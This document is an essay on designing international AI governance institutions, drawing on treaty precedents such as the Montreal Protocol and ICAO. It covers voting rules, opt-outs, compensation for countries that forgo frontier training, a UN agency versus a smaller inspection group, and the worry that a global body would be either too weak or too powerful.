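A double majority requires a decision to pass two separate counts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds even members that voted against it, though in practice members have relied on consensus. An AI treaty could require a majority of countries with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If it contained six countries, four could outvote the United States, so a double majority protects a large group better than it protects one dominant member.

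Opt-outs have kept many reluctant states inside larger agreements. Denmark belongs to the EU without using the euro, and ICAO's members may depart from a standard if they notify the organisation. Opt-outs suit subjects where countries can gain from coordinated but different rules, but not dangers such as the theft of model weights, where one country's weak security puts the others at risk. A treaty could therefore allow exceptions to its rules on public reports but none to its rules on securing weights.

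Compensation can persuade countries to join an agreement that would otherwise leave them worse off. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund for developing countries' costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich host countries would lose most from an AI pause, and nobody is likely to pay the United States enough cash to cover its loss. Importing countries could instead offer it market access or secure supplies of equipment.

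Hosts could compensate other countries too. Forethought proposes a 10% share for countries that renounce frontier training, divided partly by population and partly equally. Guaranteed access to models might matter more. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Many governments would value a promise of advance notice or continued service for hospitals and power companies, though the US government would lose some freedom to act in an emergency.

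An assembly can also begin as an advisory body and gain the right to consent later, as the European Parliament did. The Pan-African Parliament's protocol has stalled, which shows the danger of leaving each step to a new treaty. Drafters could instead write the steps into the first treaty. For example, the assembly might gain the right to approve the agency's head after five years and new safety standards after ten. Appointments are a promising power to start with. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, has little law-making power but elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights from governments' shortlists. However, automatic steps would make the first treaty harder to ratify, because governments could see in advance what powers the assembly would gain.

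### The case against a single UN agency

The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* recommends a UN framework convention on AGI and a study of whether a UN agency for it is feasible. A UN body would have clear advantages because, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* notes, the UN has universal membership and legitimacy in poorer countries. Kenya, for example, would have a seat from the start instead of waiting for a club of states to invite it.

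Combining every power in one agency would nevertheless create problems. Warnings should reach almost every country, but inspections need a small group of countries that trust one another, so a single board would probably do one of the two jobs badly. A dispute over inspections could also delay technical standards that nobody opposed.

States would also disagree over voting. Most UN bodies give each country one vote, which is one reason the United States kept the Intelsat negotiations outside the UN. Weighted votes might keep the United States in an AI agency but would remove much of the UN's appeal to poorer countries. Even supporters of global rules complain about the pace of UN negotiations. The One World Trust's *AI Global Governance*, which describes the charity's work on them with the World Federalists, calls the process "far too slow".

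None of this rules out specialised UN bodies. Regroup Playbook argues that civil aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, and ICAO is a UN agency. ICAO works partly because it sets standards while national authorities license pilots and ground aircraft. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* also reviews proposals to extend the work of existing organisations, including ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union. These organisations already have staff, members and procedures, though few of their staff know how to test a frontier model.

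Governments could therefore use a UN body for incident warnings and technical help, and a smaller group for inspections. The main drawback would be that some countries cannot afford to send experts to several organisations. Those countries could share representatives, as Caribbean countries do in some negotiations, or rely on a common secretariat.

### Too weak or too powerful?

The United States and China can reject any treaty that would restrain their companies. A body that both accept may therefore be too weak to matter, and could do harm if it reassured the public while risky training continued.

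Supporters can reply that weak agreements sometimes become stronger. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained no binding limits on chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. However, industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and frontier AI has no obvious substitute. The 1992 framework convention on climate change is a less encouraging precedent, since global emissions kept rising after governments signed it.

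Rivals may accept a restraint if it also binds the other side. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty bound both sides without a global authority, and its inspectors worked at a private company's gates. But the treaty depended on both sides' continued consent, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

States can also give up a veto in advance. In 2015 the Security Council agreed that its earlier sanctions on Iran would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto their return when Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. An AI treaty could similarly keep an emergency pause in force unless members voted to end it. This would be harder to agree on, because the permanent members gave up a veto over sanctions on another country, whereas the United States and China would be exposing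 their own companies to a pause. They might accept a pause of a few days if the same rule applied to both.

The opposite objection is that a body strong enough to restrain states would be dangerous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, because its governing board would by default control increasingly powerful systems. The project's nine founding countries contain only about 9% of the world's population, so everyone else would depend on promises from a board they could not vote out.

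Executives at a few companies already make many of these decisions, and voters did not choose those executives either. This is a good argument for public control, but not for putting all of it in one place. Companies compete with one another and are subject to national laws, whereas a global monopoly might face neither check.

Dividing the powers is a more convincing answer, because a body that can only block a dangerous training run has less opportunity to abuse its power than one that also owns the models and decides how they behave. Even without an elected global assembly, national parliaments could supervise their governments' representatives. In Denmark, ministers must get a parliamentary committee's approval for their negotiating position before important EU decisions. To supervise AI decisions well, legislators would need access to secret technical evidence. Their influence would also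 be unequal. In a body with Intelsat's voting shares, the US Congress could help to block any decision, while the Danish parliament would usually need allies abroad.
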